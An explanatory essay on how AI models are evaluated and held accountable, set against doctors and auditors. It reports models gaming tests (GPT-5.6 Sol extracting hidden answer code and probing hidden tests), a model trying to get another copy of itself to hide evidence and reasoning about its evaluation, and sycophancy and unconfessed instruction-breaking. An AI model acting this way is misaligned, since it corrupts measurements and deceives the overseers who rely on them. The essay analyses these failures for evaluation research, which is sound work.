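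Before OpenAI published the SWE-bench Verified set of coding problems in 2024, three software engineers checked each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these problems. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the full set.

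The most common fault was a test that required a detail the description never mentioned. One test required a function with a particular name, so correct solutions that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for fixes for separate bugs that the description left out.

Those faults penalize good work, but the audit also found that weak work might pass, because the problems and their solutions were public and some were in the models' training data. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce parts of the original solutions or problem descriptions word for word. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI has since found serious faults in about 30% of the replacement's 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed.

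Models can also cheat during a test. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it used a trial submission to find out what the hidden tests contained.

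| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether the model does the work it was asked to do. But a model that cheated might have been able to solve the problem honestly, so 11.3 hours may understate its ability.

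### Expert reviewers and model graders

Much professional work has no hidden test that a program can run, so a person has to read it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

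These reviewers knew the questions extremely well, but they also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own methods. Blind review by experts can also be as inconsistent as doctors' reviews of one another's cases. NeurIPS committees agreed on most decisions, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. Still, with scores this low, bias or bad luck is unlikely to explain both rejections.

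The study covers only two papers because each review took experts days. Developers could not have experts review millions of training answers this way, so they use AI models as graders. A grader scores how well an answer follows a set of written rules.

Model graders can judge work quite well. The research agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers over dozens of rounds, and the agents' own review never recommended acceptance. The AI reviewers also raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study of sycophancy, the model grader agreed with the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 examples.

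The rules used to grade a model's answers in training may themselves encourage sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values that they expected to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and had a model turn them into grading rules. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the resulting grades. When the rules emphasized these values, the trained model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the rules played them down. Emphasizing values chosen at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

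The effect is small, and it comes from a single small model and values selected to produce it. But it shows how a written standard can reintroduce client approval. No user rated these answers, but the grader followed a rule to value support and so rewarded what users like to hear.

### Duties of honesty

Some of the written rules resemble a lawyer's duty of candor because they apply even when a lie would please the client. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, says that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, even with white lies. It also says Claude should follow the standards of good professionals, such as working carefully when nobody will check and not deceiving third parties on behalf of the people it works for.

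Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models must not mislead users by making false statements or deliberately leaving out important facts. This rule mainly protects users, while outsiders depend more on rules such as those against helping with crimes like fraud. Written rules do little if no test measures whether the model follows them. The Model Spec also explicitly discourages sycophancy, as OpenAI acknowledged after the GPT-4o episode, so the company broke its own standard without noticing.

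In December 2025, OpenAI researchers reported training a version of GPT-5 to add a confession after its answer, stating whether it had followed its instructions and where it had cut corners. A grader scored the confession only for honesty, and nothing the model admitted could lower the score for its main answer. In tests meant to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases.

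Confessions reveal misconduct without preventing it, and a model can't confess to an error it hasn't detected. The method also depends on developers not lowering the main score for confessed faults. If they did, training would favour models that don't report them.

Outside investigators can also reconstruct what a model did in a serious incident, as METR did after the Hugging Face attack, but they start after the harm is done and depend on the developer for access.

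### Using a check to train or to test

The threat of a lawsuit influences a doctor because she can foresee it and has a career to lose. Training can change a model even if it has no foresight and no career. Once a grader notices a fault, the correction follows automatically, without anyone having to bring a case or persuade a judge. A grader can therefore have far more influence on a model than a court has on a doctor.

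The same power makes a grader's mistakes more serious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes 1,000 bad answers and the grader catches 980 of them. That is nearly accurate for a test, but if the grades are used to train the model, they discourage the 980 and reward the other 20. After enough training, most of the remaining bad answers may be of the kind the grader misses, so the grader will report almost no faults.

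OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, including attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found it somewhat reassuring that this misconduct was so easy to see, partly because OpenAI doesn't train against the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, so the model is under less pressure to hide its intentions there. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

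METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report, and OpenAI could have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

A check stays more independent if the developer keeps it out of training, but its results have no effect unless somebody acts on them. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update even though its expert testers had doubts about it. Even a good test becomes less informative with use. The SWE-bench problems leaked into training data through public websites, much as the PCAOB's inspection lists leaked to KPMG.

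Using a test to choose between models also weakens the test, even if no model has seen the questions. Suppose a developer makes ten versions of a model, each able to solve 70% of problems of a certain kind, and tests each version on a separately drawn set of 100. By luck alone, the best score will average about 77%. If the developer releases that version and reports its score, users will expect it to solve more problems than it can.

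### More runs than a surgeon has patients

One reply to these difficulties is that an AI model is much easier to observe than a surgeon. Nobody can repeat an operation on the same patient to see whether the result was luck, but OpenAI ran o3 on each programming problem 64 times. Kirgis and colleagues could read logs of what the agents had done at each step. They also gave one of their research questions to a second model, which failed in nearly all the same ways.

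Repetition is especially useful for finding rare faults. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 runs, a developer who runs the model 3,000 times has a 95% chance of producing it at least once. A surgeon who performs 300 operations a year would take ten years to perform as many, and her skills would have changed by then.

Even if testing produces the fault, someone still has to recognize it. Judging 3,000 outputs costs little for a program with reliable tests, but a great deal for legal or medical advice. Test runs also have to resemble real use. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, and a model that can tell a test from real work may behave better in the test. The reply is therefore strongest for work that is easy to check and weakest for credence goods.

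### Approval from within

All these checks are applied to the model from outside. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Steven Byrnes argues that outside checks explain less of people's good conduct than people usually think. If everyone were always looking for ways to cheat, the people enforcing the rules would cheat too, and no checks and balances would work. He thinks institutions don't have to be perfect because perhaps 99% of people take pride in following norms and are willing to punish those who break them. He attributes this to Approval Reward, an inner drive that might also keep a surgeon careful while her patient is asleep.

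Byrnes supports this partly by observing that a well-designed constitution doesn't quickly turn a corrupt country into Switzerland. That is plausible, but his 99% is a rough guess. In the laboratory market without rules, only 27% of anonymous sellers gave the right treatment every time. The Gujarat pollution audits are also a problem for his view, because the same firms reported more honestly under the new system of pay, assignment and re-checks. Byrnes could reply that people adopt the norms of those around them, and that lenient reports were normal in that trade. If so, the inner drive can sustain bad norms as easily as good ones.

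He doubts that external rewards can create the same drive in a machine. He argues that if someone secretly rewarded a robot whenever it followed the rules, it would learn to want to be noticed following them and would take no pride in following them unobserved. He expects AI systems built mainly on reinforcement learning to lack Approval Reward unless programmers deliberately add it, which nobody yet knows how to do.

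Language models are a harder case because they learn so much by imitating people. Byrnes accepts that they show some of the behaviour that Approval Reward produces in humans, but takes no position on whether it would persist in more powerful models. Yang and colleagues found that their models were sycophantic before any preference training, which fits the idea that imitation can teach a model to please. But those models had learned to please the user, whereas a surgeon who cares about her teachers' respect has a reason to give a patient unwelcome advice.
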